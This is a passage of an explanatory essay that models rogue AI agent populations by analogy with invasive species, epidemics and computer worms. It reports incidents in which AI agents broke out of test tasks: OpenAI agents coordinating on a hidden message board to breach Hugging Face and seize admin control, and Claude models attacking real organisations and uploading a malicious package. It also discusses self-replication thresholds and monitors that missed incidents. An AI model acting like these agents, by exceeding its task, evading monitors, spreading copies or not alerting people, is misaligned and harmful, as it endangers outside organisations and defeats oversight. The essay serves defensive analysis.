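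The invaders had other food, so they stayed numerous after their victims became rare. The victims never got the relief that rabbits get in the Lotka-Volterra model, where predators decline when prey is scarce. Guam's snakes ate lizards, the perch ate their own young, and the moa hunters also ate fish and seals. The fungus survives in frogs that tolerate it, so it can keep infecting a species that has nearly disappeared.

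The invaders also left their natural enemies behind. BirdLife International lists the lack of enemies on Guam as one reason for the snake's success. This explanation is harder to test, but it fits the successes of biological control.

Finally, the victims had nowhere to go. Guam's birds had no snake-free forest to retreat to, and a cichlid can't leave its lake. Although the fungus crossed continents, the frogs that suffered most tended to have small ranges, and a frog species that lives on one mountain is effectively confined there. The survivors were often those with a refuge, such as streetlamps for starlings or high peaks for tree snails.

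These features describe the disasters but don't predict them very well, because many harmless newcomers also arrive on islands without their enemies and find animals that have never met them.

### Most newcomers do little harm

The British biologists Mark Williamson and Alastair Fitter summarized the odds in 1996 as the "tens rule". About one in ten imported species escapes into the wild, one in ten of those establishes itself, and one in ten of those becomes a pest, so about one escaped species in a hundred becomes a pest. They presented the rule as a rough average, with each step ranging from about 5 to 20 percent.

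Later researchers found that the rule often underestimates the danger. Jonathan Jeschke and David Strayer (2005) examined vertebrates that people had moved between Europe and North America. About half of the species released established themselves, and about half of those spread widely. That is one in four overall, although a species that spreads is not necessarily a pest. Snail predators fell between the rule's estimate and the vertebrate figures. In Hawaii, people released 17 species of predatory snail and at least three established themselves, according to *Biological Control of Pest Non-Marine Molluscs*.

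In 2023, IPBES, an intergovernmental body that assesses research on biodiversity, reported that people had established more than 37,000 species outside their native ranges. It found evidence of harm from more than 3,500, or a little over 9 percent. The true share may be higher, because many of the others remain unstudied. Invasive species had contributed to 60 percent of recorded global extinctions and were the only cause of 16 percent. About 90 percent of the extinctions that IPBES attributed mainly to invasive species happened on islands.

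Even a low rate of harm can therefore add up to a great deal of damage, because there are so many newcomers. If each rogue agent independently had a 0.1 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster among 1,000 rogue agents would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent.

The rate for species may also be a poor guide to the rate for rogue agents. Most introduced species arrive by accident in places that don't suit them. A rogue agent would already be running in the environment it had to survive in, and by definition would resist being stopped. On the other hand, nobody was watching for most of the species when they arrived.

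### Which disasters leave witnesses?

Biologists study destructive invasions more than harmless ones, and a species that dies out soon after it arrives may leave no record, so a reader who knows only the famous cases will overestimate how often newcomers destroy communities.

Some of the destruction also goes unrecorded. Snails leave shells, so researchers can tell that a species once existed, but most invertebrates leave nothing identifiable. Gerlach calls losses that are impossible to assess "dark extinctions." The frog declines nearly went unexplained too, since scientists didn't identify the fungus until the worst decade was over.

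The bias is even stronger for the largest disasters, because a disaster that killed every observer would leave nobody to record it. Suppose a thousand planets had life and an invader sterilized 900 of them. Everyone on the remaining 100 would look back on an unbroken history of life and might conclude that such disasters never happen. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2010) called this effect the "anthropic shadow". Because of it, life's survival on Earth so far is weak evidence that an invader could not end it. The effect doesn't conceal smaller disasters, such as the loss of a tenth of all species, since those would usually leave observers and fossils.

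### Would a rogue AI find the same conditions?

The world would have no experience with its first strong rogue AI. Security teams' long experience with criminals and malicious software would help as long as the AI used familiar methods. They can also practice against AI systems in closed tests, an advantage Guam's birds never had. But they can practice only against systems they can contain, and the first strong rogue AI might be more capable than those.

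A rogue agent would probably also have the equivalent of other food. It could steal money, earn it, or rent processors from many companies, so ruining one victim would not cut off its supplies. It would still depend on the people who run power stations and chip factories, unless machines took over that work.

Whether a rogue AI would have enemies is unknown. Other AI systems and security companies might be strong enough to stop it, or it might persuade or take over some of them. The answer depends partly on how much people invest in defense beforehand, so studying past invasions can't settle the question.

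Only some things would have a refuge from a rogue AI. Offline backups could preserve data and software, but the computers that run banks, hospitals and power grids have to stay connected to work, and people have no refuge beyond Earth.

The rescue of Guam's rail and the tree snails also depended on people who understood what was happening, could move the survivors to safety, and were in no danger from the snake or the predatory snail. The mammoths and moa had no such helpers, and people facing a rogue AI wouldn't either.

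No known invader, including those described here, has ended all life. Guam still has forests, lizards and insects. Microbes that oxygen kills survived the Great Oxidation in places the oxygen did not reach. Living things use so many different habitats and sources of energy that one newcomer is unlikely to take or poison them all.

This is limited comfort for people, who are a single species. They resemble the survivors in some ways, since more than eight billion of them live across almost every climate and can eat many kinds of food. But they are also large and slow to reproduce, as many of the victims were. Most people now depend on electricity and long-distance food deliveries, which a rogue AI could disrupt without attacking anyone directly.

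## What decides whether a rogue population grows or dies out?

The Nile perch of Lake Victoria could have descended from four young fish, because for decades the population added fish faster than it lost them. A population of rogue agents would probably start small too. Whether it grew would depend on how fast it added agents, how fast defenders shut them down and, if the agents worked together, how many there were at the start.

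### New cases per case

Epidemiologists compare gains and losses by counting how many people each infected person infects on average. An outbreak grows when this average is above 1. In a population where nobody is immune, the average is called the basic reproduction number, or R0. If R0 is 3, one case leads to 3, then 9, then 27. If R0 is 0.5, 100 cases lead to 50, then 25, and the outbreak dies out.

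Immunity lowers the number of people each patient infects. If R0 is 3 and two-thirds of the people a patient meets are immune, the patient infects one person on average instead of three. Immunity in a share v of the population reduces the number to R0 × (1 − v), which equals 1 when v = 1 − 1/R0. Above that share, the population has herd immunity, and outbreaks shrink even though some people have no protection. *Herd Immunity to Ebolaviruses Is Not a Realistic Target* puts the threshold at 67 percent for an R0 of 3, 80 percent for 5 and 95 percent for 20. Measles also requires about 95 percent, according to *Can the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron Variant Confer Natural Immunity against COVID-19?* An imperfect vaccine has to reach more people. With an R0 of 5, a vaccine that works in 80 percent of recipients would have to reach everyone.

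*Key questions for modelling COVID-19 exit strategies* warns that reaching the threshold does not end an epidemic. If 10,000 people have a disease when the reproduction number falls to 0.9, they infect 9,000 others, who infect 8,100, and so on until another 90,000 people have caught it.

For a rogue agent, the equivalent number is how many working copies it sets up before somebody shuts it down. Suppose an agent tries to set up a copy once an hour and succeeds 10 percent of the time. An agent that lasts 5 hours leaves half a copy on average, so the population dies out. An agent that lasts 20 hours leaves two copies, so the population grows. The break-even lifetime is 10 hours. Defenders can shorten the agents' lives by increasing the removal rate, which is the share of the population they shut down in a given time. They can also secure the machines that agents might break into, which is the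 counterpart of vaccination.

Securing servers may work less well than vaccination. A person with measles meets a limited number of people, whereas an agent that fails to break into one server can try another within seconds. If 95 percent of servers were secure, the agent might search longer for the rest. The herd immunity formula fits better where the agent gets only a few tries, such as when it applies for an account with one of the few companies that rent out large numbers of processors.

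Luck also matters while the population is small. In the simplest model, where copying and shutdowns happen at constant average rates and R0 is above 1, a single agent and all its copies die out with probability 1/R0. If R0 is 2, that happens half the time. If ten agents start separately, all ten and their copies die out only about once in 1,000 cases. So a company that has seen two or three escaped agents fail to spread can't conclude that the next one will fail too.

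### The cost of waiting an hour

A population that starts with one agent and doubles every hour reaches about 4,000 agents after 12 hours and 17 million after 24. The body faces a similar race during the week or so it needs to multiply its matching T cells.

A short delay can decide the outcome if defenders have limited capacity. Suppose a rogue population starts with one agent and doubles every hour, and defenders can shut down 1,000 agents an hour. If they start after 9 hours, they face 512 agents. Those double to 1,024 within the hour, the defenders remove 1,000, and they easily remove the rest in the next hour. If they start after 10 hours, they face 1,024 agents, which double to 2,048, and 1,048 remain after the first hour. The population grows slowly at first, to 1,096 an hour later, but exceeds 25,000 ten hours after the defenders started.

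Against these defenders, the invaders' critical population size is 1,000, meaning their population shrinks below that number and grows above it. Some animals, such as periodical cicadas, survive in the same way. The cicadas come out of the ground in such numbers that birds eat their fill and most of the insects still live to breed.

Hourly doubling is plausible for software. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) timed AI agents that broke into laboratory servers and set up working copies of a language model there. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes. The paper cites a security company's estimate that organizations take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion. One copy doubling every hour for 10 days would become more than 10^72 copies, so the population would run out of suitable machines long before then. If detection took that long,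 the growth rate would affect only how soon the population reached its limit, and the damage would depend mostly on how many machines the agent could use.

### An early calculation about self-copying machines

The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas studied a similar race for nanomachines after Joy's *Wired* essay revived the fear that runaway replicators might consume the living world. He tried to calculate how fast that could happen and whether anyone would notice in time. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) estimated that the smallest workable replicator would need about 70 million atoms and 100 seconds to copy itself. If nothing slowed them, the descendants of one such machine could consume all living matter in about 7,600 seconds, a little over two hours.

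Distance would slow the machines somewhat. Drifting on the wind from a single release, they would need more than three weeks to cover the globe, but releasing them at a million sites could cut that to about 40 minutes.

Heat is a much stronger limit. Building a kilogram of these machines would release roughly 100 megajoules. At full speed, the population would begin to overheat its surroundings after converting only about 0.001 percent of living matter, so the last 17 or so doublings would have to be much slower. A population that kept the warming to about 4°C would need around 20 months to finish. Freitas concluded that the heat from fast replicators would reveal them, and that slow ones would leave time for a defense. Both conclusions hold only if somebody is watching, so he recommended continuous infrared monitoring of the Earth by satellite.

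The margin is much smaller in his "gray dust" scenario, in which airborne machines use sunlight and carbon dioxide to replicate. Instruments would first notice them after about 1.85 days, when they blocked 1 percent of sunlight. About 3.5 hours later they would block nearly all of it. Nobody could design and build a response in that time, so Freitas proposed preparing one in advance. Aircraft or rockets would release 88 kilograms of defensive machines over each of a million sites, and these would sweep the air with fine nets in about a day. The lack of light would also slow the dust's growth once the sky was dark.

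Freitas also calculated how many defenders it takes to hold a population steady. The ratio of defenders to replicators has to be at least the time a defender needs to find and destroy one replicator, divided by the time a replicator needs to copy itself. If finding and destroying a replicator takes 6 minutes and copying takes an hour, one defender can hold back ten replicators. If finding and destroying it takes a day, it takes 24 defenders to hold back one replicator.

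He expected destruction to be much faster than copying, because wrecking a complex machine usually takes less effort than building one. That may not hold for software, which is easy to copy. Deleting a program takes seconds, but finding it may take days.

The argument from heat doesn't apply well to a rogue AI either. It needs processors and electricity, but it could take over machines that are already running, so total power use might hardly change. Air and colleagues point out that a self-copying agent leaves signs such as very large file transfers and unusual processor activity. But ordinary AI companies produce the same signs every day, whereas no natural process would produce the heat of a replicator swarm.

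### When a larger group is more capable

In all these calculations except the one with overworked defenders, the size of the population doesn't affect whether it grows. Each agent has the same chance of copying itself, whether it is alone or one of a million. But AI agents can work together, and a larger group may break into systems that a smaller one can't.

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, built a model to find out what difference this makes. They count only active AI systems that can help to add more, so a copied file that nobody runs doesn't count. Their starting point is a population of N agents that work separately:

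τ × dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

Here τ is the average length of an attempt to add agents, q is the chance that an agent's attempt succeeds, κ is how many agents a successful attempt adds, and μ is the share of existing agents lost during an attempt. The population grows when q is greater than μ/κ, whatever N is. If each success adds one agent and defenders remove 20 percent of agents per attempt, the population grows only if more than 20 percent of attempts succeed. This is equivalent to the epidemic threshold R0 > 1, with R0 = κq/μ.

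In the second version, the agents make one joint attempt, and its chance of success, p(N), rises with the size of the group. Crawley and Tanaka treat a break-in as a search through a branching tree of possible steps. Searching one step deeper multiplies the number of paths by a fixed factor, and they assume that it also solves a fixed share of the cases that were still failing. A larger group can divide up the paths and search deeper. This gives

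p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N/N₀)^(−β)

where p₀ is the success rate that testers measured with a group of N₀ agents. The number β is the collaboration gain, which sets how much a larger group helps. With their illustrative value of 0.035, doubling the group reduces the chance of failure by only about 2.4 percent.

Even this small gain creates a critical population size. Let p* stand for the break-even success rate, μ/κ. Setting p(N) equal to p* and solving for N gives

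critical size = N₀ × ((1 − p₀)/(1 − p*))^(1/β)

In the paper's example, testers find that a group of 16 agents succeeds 10 percent of the time, while the break-even rate is 20 percent. The ratio of the failure rates is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and raising it to the power of 1/0.035 gives about 28.9. Multiplying by 16 gives a break-even size of about 463 agents. A group of 16 would therefore shrink and a group of 500 would grow, even though the individual agents are equally capable.

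Ecologists call this kind of threshold a strong Allee effect, after Warder Clyde Allee. A population below the threshold declines even in a good habitat. In 1932 Allee and a colleague found that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. The review *The spread of non‐native species* explains that a strong Allee effect can slow an invasion, because the few animals that travel far ahead of the rest tend to die out. It is unclear how common such thresholds are. Anderson, Gillingham and colleagues (2025) note in *Can a Mate‐Finding Allee Effect Be Elicited to Help Eradicate Invasive Mammals?* that researchers have measured few Allee effects in nature.

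A threshold would make a rogue population easier to eliminate, because defenders wouldn't have to find every copy. *Seasonal reproduction leads to population collapse and an Allee effect* reports the suggestion that a pest will die out once its density falls below the threshold. In the example, defenders who cut 1,000 agents to 400 could rely on the usual removal rate to eliminate the rest. They could also cut communications to split the agents into three groups of 333, each of which would be below the threshold and would shrink. If the agents didn't collaborate, any survivor could start the growth again as long as its success rate was above break-even.

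This hope depends on the model's assumption that a group's ability depends only on its present size, so a population that shrinks from 1,000 to 400 loses what the larger group could do. Real agents may not fit that assumption because they can keep notes, as OpenAI's did on an internal message board before they breached Hugging Face in July 2026. If 1,000 agents found a way into a common type of server and wrote it down, the remaining 400 could still use it.

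### How far the threshold moves

The critical size is extremely sensitive to its inputs because the formula raises the fraction to a power of nearly 29. The table varies the example while keeping 16 agents in the test and β at 0.035.

| Case | Success rate of 16 agents | Break-even success rate | Critical population size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.10 | 0.20 | about 460 |
| Faster removal | 0.10 | 0.25 | about 2,900 |
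| Removal twice as fast | 0.10 | 0.40 | about 1.7 million |
| More capable agents | 0.15 | 0.20 | about 90 |
| More capable agents and faster removal | 0.15 | 0.25 | about 570 |

Defenders could raise the threshold about sixfold by removing 25 percent of agents during each attempt instead of 20 percent. They could get the same result by lowering κ so that each successful break-in adds fewer agents, for instance by limiting how many servers one account can rent.

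But a small improvement in the agents would cancel most of the gain from faster removal. Developers release more capable models every few months, and removal that was more than fast enough for one model might be too slow for the next, so Crawley and Tanaka want developers to re-estimate the threshold for each generation.

Any estimate of the critical size would be very rough at present. The best available evidence on collaboration gain comes from OpenAI's published results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of writing attacks for known software flaws, Crawley and Tanaka's fits give values of β from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the model did. In the original example, those two values give critical sizes of about 1,800 and 90. Each fit also rests on only three group sizes, and Crawley and Tanaka caution against extending the curves to larger groups.

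Growth just above the threshold would be slow. The formula for p(N) gives 1,000 agents in the original example a success rate of about 22 percent, barely above break-even. If each success added one agent per member, the population would grow by about 2 percent per attempt at first and would need more than 20 attempts to double. That is far slower than doubling every hour, and it would leave time to respond if anyone noticed.

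### What the model leaves out

Crawley and Tanaka call their work a toy theory and list its assumptions, one of which is that resources never run short. In reality, each success would add fewer agents as unused processors and stolen passwords became scarce, so the population would eventually stop growing, as the population of every species does.

They also assume at first that useful work grows in proportion to the size of the group. In an appendix they test what happens if it doesn't:

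- If the benefit of adding agents levels off, with most of the gain reached by a few thousand agents, the threshold rises to about 550. If β is also below about 0.026, no population grows at all.
- If large groups get in their own way, so that adding agents eventually reduces the useful work, the population grows only between about 760 and 2,600 agents. It can't grow past the upper figure, so crowding would contain it.

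A more doubtful assumption is that the population loses the same share of its agents whatever its size. A large population might be easier to notice, which would raise the share. It might also overwhelm the people hunting it, as with the defenders who could shut down only 1,000 agents an hour, which would lower the share. These effects would move the threshold in opposite directions, and nobody has measured which is stronger.

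The model also has no equation for the defenders. They could pool their discoveries just as the attackers do, and thousands of cooperating monitors might improve faster than the population they were hunting. The 1.7 million in the table gives an idea of how much doubling the removal rate could achieve. But the defenders might not cooperate, since many of them would work for competing companies.

A rogue population may also lose many of its agents at once, which would help the defenders. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, point out that copies of one AI system are prone to correlated failures. Suppose a rogue population grows by 20 percent a day for nine days, and on the tenth day a software update closes the hole it depends on and removes 90 percent of it. The average daily change is a gain of 9 percent, but the population ends at about half its original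 size, because 1.2^9 × 0.1 is about 0.52.

Lo and Zhao add that recovery after such a failure often depends on people, who repair machines and restart systems. In their model, this dependence can give AI systems a lasting reason to be useful to people, if people restore the helpful systems first. The advantage of being useful disappears if the systems learn to restore themselves, or if there are too many for people to help effectively. A rogue population that depended on hacked servers and had nobody to restart it would be weakest just after a shared failure, so defenders should be ready to hunt the survivors then.

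### What tests of self-copying have found

Several research groups have tested whether AI models can set up working copies of themselves or of other models. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in December 2025, covers simplified versions of the tasks involved, such as buying processor time from a cloud company. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. They were better at the early stages, obtaining money and processors, than at installing a copy on a new machine and keeping it running. AISI judged that models would probably fail under real conditions, and it had not seen any model try to copy itself without being prompted to.

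*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) gives more reason to worry that models would try to replicate. It tested 21 agents in settings that imitated real computer systems, without directly instructing them to copy themselves, and found that the risk was widespread but depended heavily on the situation. According to Air and colleagues, more than half of the models attempted to replicate when they had access to a cluster of servers and were under operational pressure. This result is compatible with AISI's, because an agent that adds copies to keep a service running isn't necessarily trying to escape. But it suggests that a rogue population could begin with an agent that was only trying to finish its work.

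Air and colleagues tested whether AI models could carry out the whole sequence, from breaking into a server to running a working copy of themselves on it. Across three releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus, the success rate rose from 6 percent for the May 2025 release to 81 percent for the February 2026 release. In some experiments with open models, the new copy then set up another on a different machine.

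Those figures come from deliberately weak targets. Each server had one simple flaw and no defenses, and the researchers told the agent which server to attack. The Claude models also copied an open model instead of their own weights, which they couldn't reach. Outside the laboratory, an agent would first have to find servers it could break into with powerful enough processors, and Air and colleagues think this would be the main obstacle. In terms of the growth equation, their experiments measured success against an easy target, but they give little idea of how many suitable machines an agent would find or how fast defenders would remove it.

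None of these tests measured how success changes with the size of the group, which is what the critical population size depends on. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on a famous mathematics problem in September 2026, but its published results on security-related tasks cover groups of at most 16. Crawley and Tanaka propose "population pacing", in which developers increase the number of agents gradually, measure at each step how well the group can acquire new machines, and keep the number in use below the estimated threshold. The tests would be expensive and would need a very secure environment, because a group large enough to reveal the threshold would be large enough to grow if it escaped.

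## Who has stopped runaway software in practice?

Tests of self-copying agents measure what the agents can do but leave out most of the defense, which real incidents include. For each incident, we can ask who noticed the runaway software, how long that took, who stopped it, and whether they did so through many separate efforts or central control. The oldest cases are worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer without help from users.

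### A worm that programmers stopped in about a day

On November 2, 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm onto the internet, which then linked about 60,000 computers. The worm checked whether a machine already had a copy, but Morris made it ignore the answer one time in seven so that nobody could block it by faking a copy. Machines filled up with copies and became extremely slow. Administrators noticed within hours. The worm is usually estimated to have reached about 6,000 computers, though that figure began as a guess.

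Programmers at Berkeley, MIT, Purdue and other universities captured copies of the 1988 Morris worm and took them apart. Eugene Spafford of Purdue, who wrote one of the first analyses, reported that the Berkeley group had worked out steps to halt the worm by 5 a.m., less than 12 hours after the first sighting. Purdue published a simpler method that evening. Nobody directed this work, which makes it the best example of a distributed defense against runaway software, although it relied on people rather than automated defenses.

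Communication was the main weakness in the response to the Morris worm. Many sites protected themselves by disconnecting from the network, which also cut them off from the fixes. A friend of Morris, the worm's author, sent out anonymous instructions for stopping it during the first night, but network trouble delayed them for more than a day. Within weeks, DARPA set up a center at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate future responses.

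### The worm that hunted another worm

The Blaster worm appeared on August 11, 2003, and made many Windows computers restart repeatedly, so their owners noticed at once. Twenty-six days earlier, Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw Blaster used, but millions of people had not installed it. Microsoft later estimated that Blaster infected at least 8 million computers.

The response was mostly centralized. Internet providers blocked the worm's traffic, and Microsoft supplied the fix and later a removal tool. Infected computers were due to flood one of Microsoft's update addresses on August 16, so Microsoft retired the address the day before. But owners still had to repair their machines one at a time.

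A week after Blaster, an unknown author released Welchia, the closest thing yet to the hunter/killer AI that Vermeer proposed. It entered computers through the same flaw, deleted Blaster and installed Microsoft's fix. In the immune analogy, it recognized and removed the invader, then vaccinated the host. Its copies were programmed to delete themselves after a set date.

Each copy of Welchia also searched for new machines by sending huge numbers of test messages, which overloaded networks. The worm disrupted check-in at Air Canada and slowed the internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps. Administrators then had two worms to remove. Each copy did roughly what its author intended, but their combined traffic caused harm, and nobody could recall them. A slower-spreading Welchia might have done better. Cowpox, the spreading cure for AI agents, avoids the traffic problem because it travels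 in messages the agents would have sent anyway.

### Conficker and the working group

Conficker appeared in November 2008, about four weeks after Microsoft had fixed the flaw it used. It infected millions of computers, as many as 15 million by some estimates. Its creators wanted to control these machines, so it was much quieter than Blaster, and it was security companies that raised the alarm. Every day, each infected computer calculated a list of 250 internet addresses and checked them for orders, so the creators had to register only one of them to take command.

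In February 2009, Microsoft announced a coalition of security companies, researchers and organizations that run the internet's address system. It became known as the Conficker Working Group. Its members calculated which addresses computers infected with the Conficker worm would contact for instructions and registered those addresses first, so the computers received none.

The worm's creators responded in March with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day in more than 100 national domains. Each infected computer tried 500 of them, so it had a 1 percent chance of checking any particular address on a given day. If the group had overlooked one address, the creators could have used it to reach about 10,000 of every million infected computers in a day. The group persuaded registries around the world to block the addresses. In April the creators still got an update out, because infected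 computers could pass it directly to one another, but the creators used it only for spam and fake antivirus software.

In its own review, the group said its greatest success was keeping the worm's authors from controlling the network, and its greatest failure was being unable to clean the infected computers. A worm can keep spreading from a single copy, so the remaining copies did not die out. Hadi Asghari, Michael Ciere and Michel van Eeten (2015) found nearly a million machines still infected six years later. National programs to help owners clean their computers had made no visible difference.

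The coalition was distributed in that its members were competing companies and volunteers, but its main tool was centralized because only a registry can block an address for everyone. A rogue agent that rented servers or queried commercial models would similarly depend on a few organizations.

### A message board for 1,200 agents

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case involving AI agents. OpenAI published a technical report on it in August. On the same day METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published an independent study of the agents' behavior. The agents were taking a test of their hacking ability, and many had tasks that were accidentally impossible. They looked for ways to cheat, which led them to one another and then to Hugging Face. The main events were these:

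- **May 12:** An agent in training leaves a note for other agents in an internal software store. Others find such notes the next day and add their own. Later that month, an OpenAI team sees an agent doing this.
- **June 27:** A monitoring tool raises an alarm. Staff trace it to the hacking test and decide that they don't need to stop the test.
- **July 5:** After the agents' activity crashes the store, staff find that agents have taken control of it. They take it offline, replace it and resume testing on July 7.
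- **July 8:** Agents build a new message board in the replacement.
- **July 11:** Agents get into Hugging Face's systems.
- **July 13:** Hugging Face locks them out.
- **July 19 and 20:** Another alarm leads OpenAI to discover that the attackers were its own agents.

OpenAI's alarms worked better than its response to them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The June alarm came two weeks before the break-in. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and reports that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not grasp in early July how significant the message board was.

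Hugging Face noticed the attack first, with help from language models that sort its security alerts. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), connections between several alerts revealed the break-in. Staff then closed the flaw, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. AI agents reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. The attack had unfolded over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day.

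OpenAI learned of its role in the attack on Hugging Face almost by accident. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), gives the sequence. When Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI asked whether it was among the victims. A few days later, OpenAI reported finding Hugging Face credentials while investigating its own agents. Hugging Face had already replaced them, and the two companies realized they were investigating the same incident.

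It is harder to establish who stopped the agents. Around 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of them stopped running at the same moment. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) could not establish why, but says that some outside process probably ended the runs. The 11 most important coordinators it identified were all gone by early that morning. This was the largest drop in the number of attacking agents, and it came before Hugging Face cut off access.

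OpenAI's own measures were central. On July 20, it blocked the test everywhere and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By July 23, it had shut down all work that used the research models involved, though it found one more version still running on July 29.

Shutting down the agents did not remove the keys and code they had left in storage. On July 19, agents running a different model found these and used them to regain control of the software store. Defenders who reduce the number of rogue agents therefore also have to find what those agents left behind.

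### Did any agent object?

About 1,200 agents used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined in. Many had noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One continued, reasoning that the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

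METR found few objections among the agents. One judged the activity malicious and stayed out. Another kept going but avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. A third vetoed another agent's proposal to email a dataset's owner and ask for access, because it considered this manipulating a person, and the other agent complied.

No agent alerted a human, and a search of the transcripts found only three to six that considered it. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, while others saw no way to reach a person and did not look for one. Some instead posted their concerns on the message board, so their reports went to the attackers.

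Yet the agents developed several habits that supporters of AI defense hope for. They told one another to hold or stop risky actions. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically, a form of identification similar to the certificates proposed for defensive agents. Others gave up their chance of passing the test to run experiments for the group, as a T cell may die for the body. A researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in some settings, which might explain part of this. The agents cooperated without a central controller, and their cooperation served the group's own project at the expense of outsiders.

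About 95 percent of the agents ran one research model, and most or all of the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. A more varied group might have contained more objectors. The investigators also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, so it might have missed some objections or made the agents look better than they were.

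These agents only loosely fit the definition of a rogue agent. They pursued a goal that nobody had approved and worked around automated security, but they seldom reasoned about hiding from people. When Hugging Face cut them off, some waited for access to return. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". An agent trying to survive would have been much harder to remove.

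### Break-ins that the victims missed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organizations. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the models connected. The earliest incident dated to April, and Anthropic discovered all three in late July. The two organizations it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

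In September, Anthropic published a fuller account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added a fourth incident, from January. The first search had missed it, so it went unnoticed for about seven months.

In most of these cases nobody stopped the model. Each run ended after 10 to 34 hours of active work. One research model stopped its attack when it realized that its target was real, but when Anthropic reran it from points in the same transcript, it usually kept attacking. In the January incident, the model broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abandon its task. Agents need a way to stop a task and someone to report problems to.

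In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes, and PyPI's automated security systems removed it after about an hour. By then 15 real systems had installed it. One of them belonged to a security company that routinely installs packages to check them for malicious code. The package stole the company's credentials, and Claude used them to get further into its systems. Claude got in through the company's scanner, much as HIV enters the body through the immune system's own cells.

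Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. A deliberately broad filter flagged 9.2 million of them, more than any human team could have read, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Those incidents comprised seven runs, which illustrates the base-rate problem: there were about 1.3 million flagged transcripts for each run.

Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the three main incidents. The monitors that block actions as they happen caught the incidents reliably. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterward missed the PyPI incident because it concluded from that reasoning that the environment was simulated.

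Testers can also notice such behavior themselves. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 access to the live internet in a test and reported that it took unauthorized actions there.

### Moltbook

In late January 2026, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a discussion site where only AI agents were supposed to post. Within days the site claimed to have about 1.5 million agents. Posts about a new religion and private languages for agents led some observers to fear that the agents were organizing themselves.

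The actual emergency was a security flaw, which outside researchers at the security company Wiz found in about three days. By January 31, they had discovered that anybody could read the site's database, including the agents' login keys, and change its posts. They also found that only about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, and that nothing stopped a person from posting as an agent. The site's operators fixed the flaw centrally, closing the database within hours of the warning.

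One popular post looks like distributed defense. It warned that an agent had scanned 286 add-ons for the agent software OpenClaw and found one, disguised as a weather tool, that stole credentials. If agents did this on their own initiative, they were protecting other agents. But a person could have written the post or ordered the scan, and only the people who ran the add-on library could remove the harmful add-on for everyone.

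### Stopping agents from the center

Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has adopted a stricter rule for stopping its own systems. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI now halts a process if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert about it is a false alarm. After the June alarm, OpenAI took 23 days to block the hacking test.

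Under the new 30-minute rule, a flagged process also stops unless staff can show that it is harmless. In June, the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. A T cell does the opposite of the new rule and holds back unless a second signal confirms the danger. OpenAI can be quicker to stop a test because its staff can restart it, whereas the body can't easily restore tissue it has destroyed.

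The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. That is well below the worst case Barak allowed for, in which monitoring a system takes more computing power than running it. An automated AI investigator does much of the first sorting by examining suspicious activity, and it can alert staff.

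A company's halt system reaches only the machines it controls. If an agent set up a copy on a hacked server elsewhere, OpenAI would need help from the server's owner or hosting company, just as the Conficker group needed help from the registries. The halt system also has to stay out of the agents' reach, which is a concern because they made themselves administrators of the software store.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

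Defenders can also protect systems by repairing the flaws that a worm or rogue agent would use, and AI has made those flaws much easier to find. But repairs can lag behind discoveries. After agents crashed the software store in early July, OpenAI blocked the route they had used to take control of it and reported the flaw to the store's developer. Within days, agents found another, previously unknown flaw in the same software and used it to reach the internet. On July 19, they used a publicly known flaw in Linux to take control of a machine that ran the store.

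A known flaw can stay open for a long time. Someone has to confirm it, write a patch and check that the patch doesn't break anything else. Then every owner has to install it, and since the CrowdStrike outage, owners have had a good reason to test updates first. The Blaster and Conficker worms both spread through flaws that Microsoft had patched about four weeks earlier.

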